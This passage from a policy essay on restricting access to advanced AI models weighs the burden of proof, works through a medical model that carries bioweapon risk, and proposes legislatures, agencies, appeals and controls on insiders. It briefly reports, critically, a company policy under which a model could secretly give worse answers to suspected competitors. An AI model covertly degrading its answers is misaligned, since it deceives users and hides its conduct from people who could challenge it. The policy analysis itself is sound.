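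A third approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict access. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their later essay, they say that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it aims to prevent harm that hasn't yet happened, if it limits people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or if officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models had all three features.

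Republican theorists would place this burden of justification on companies as well as governments. Otherwise, a company could keep its best model to itself without explaining why.

### A model for medicine and dangerous biology

Suppose a new model is excellent at diagnosing rare diseases but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. If its developer releases the weights, better diagnosis will save 20,000 lives a year. The release will also raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people, by an amount that experts estimate at anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The developer could instead offer a hosted service with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, which would keep 90 percent of the medical benefit and only 5 percent of the added risk.

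| Arrangement | Net lives saved a year if the risk is lowest | Net lives saved a year if the risk is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 19,900 | −80,000 |
| Filtered service | 17,995 | 13,000 |
| Developer's staff only | 0 | 0 |

(The table ignores any danger from the staff and any benefit from their research.)

Judged by their harms and benefits, open weights are better than the filtered service only if they increase the risk by less than about 1 in 4,750 a year, and nobody knows whether the increase is that small. But the filtered service saves many lives across the whole range of estimates, so even someone who distrusts the estimates has good reason to choose it over restricting the model to staff.

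If access is a right, patients have a strong claim to the diagnosis, and everyone has a strong claim not to die in an epidemic. The filtered service largely respects both, but the filter would also block some honest vaccine researchers. If we only compare harms and benefits, the lives saved easily outweigh their loss. But if they have a right to do their work, the government owes them another way to do it, such as vetted access to the unfiltered model. Whether they also keep a right to the weights depends on how large the risk is. An added risk of 1 in 100 a year is surely a grave danger, but reasonable people could disagree about 1 in 100,000, so this approach still needs estimates of the risk.

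To meet the burden of proof, the government would have to show that the model gives attackers significantly more help than they can already get, and that screening DNA orders wouldn't be enough. Trusted experts could test this, but publishing everything they found might help attackers, so independent reviewers would have to examine some of the evidence in private. The government could probably justify filtering dangerous requests, because that has little effect on most patients, but it couldn't justify banning the medical service.

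The weights are a harder case because a mistaken release can't be undone, yet the burden of proof favours release when there is no good evidence either way. It seems better to reverse the burden for a limited time, so that the developer has to show that release is safe enough. Defenders of open models could object that nobody can prove a model will never help a terrorist, which is a good reason to ask for specified tests rather than proof.

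All three approaches therefore favour the filtered service over a ban or immediate release of the weights. But the table leaves out the power the service would give its developer over patients who rely on it. How serious that is depends on who sets the filter and who can overrule them.

### Who may decide?

Developers know their models best, but Karpf questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei recognises part of the problem. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Governments have more authority to make rules for everyone, but ministers can use that authority against their critics. It would be better for a legislature to set the criteria, an independent agency to apply them, and courts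 to hear appeals. This would satisfy Lovett if the rules were effective and public, and Pettit if citizens really controlled the legislature.

People need to know the criteria for restricting access. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly make answers worse when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Secrecy made the policy harder to challenge, since people can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. A government could announce that it restricts help with making viruses more dangerous without publishing the questions it uses to test for this.

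Restrictions should also expire unless the agency renews them on fresh evidence. If attackers can get a similar open model within months, the restriction will soon burden honest users without stopping attackers. The agency should therefore have to show what defences it has built in the meantime. The agency might have to renew a restriction for years if the danger has no good defence, but it would still have to explain why each time.

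If the agency refuses a vaccine researcher access, the researcher should be able to appeal to someone who can overrule it. The appeal has to be quick, because permission that comes two years later may be useless if better models have replaced the one requested. Judges or reviewers with security clearance could examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish.

The rules also have to apply to insiders. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Two researchers quoted in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) say companies often haven't put such safeguards in place. If a model is too dangerous for a university with good security, the developer's staff shouldn't be free to use it however they like.

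Insiders don't need exactly the same rules as the public, since someone has to run a dangerous model to test it. Staff at the world's only two laboratories authorised to keep smallpox virus, for example, work under strict rules and international inspection. A developer could similarly be required to record every use of a restricted model, get a second person's approval for risky experiments, and admit outside evaluators. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. They would be a much stronger check if they could also stop an experiment.

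A developer has a reason to exaggerate a model's danger if calling it dangerous keeps out competitors and the public but not the developer's own staff. Restricting staff as well would give the developer a reason to play the danger down instead, so someone else should test the model.
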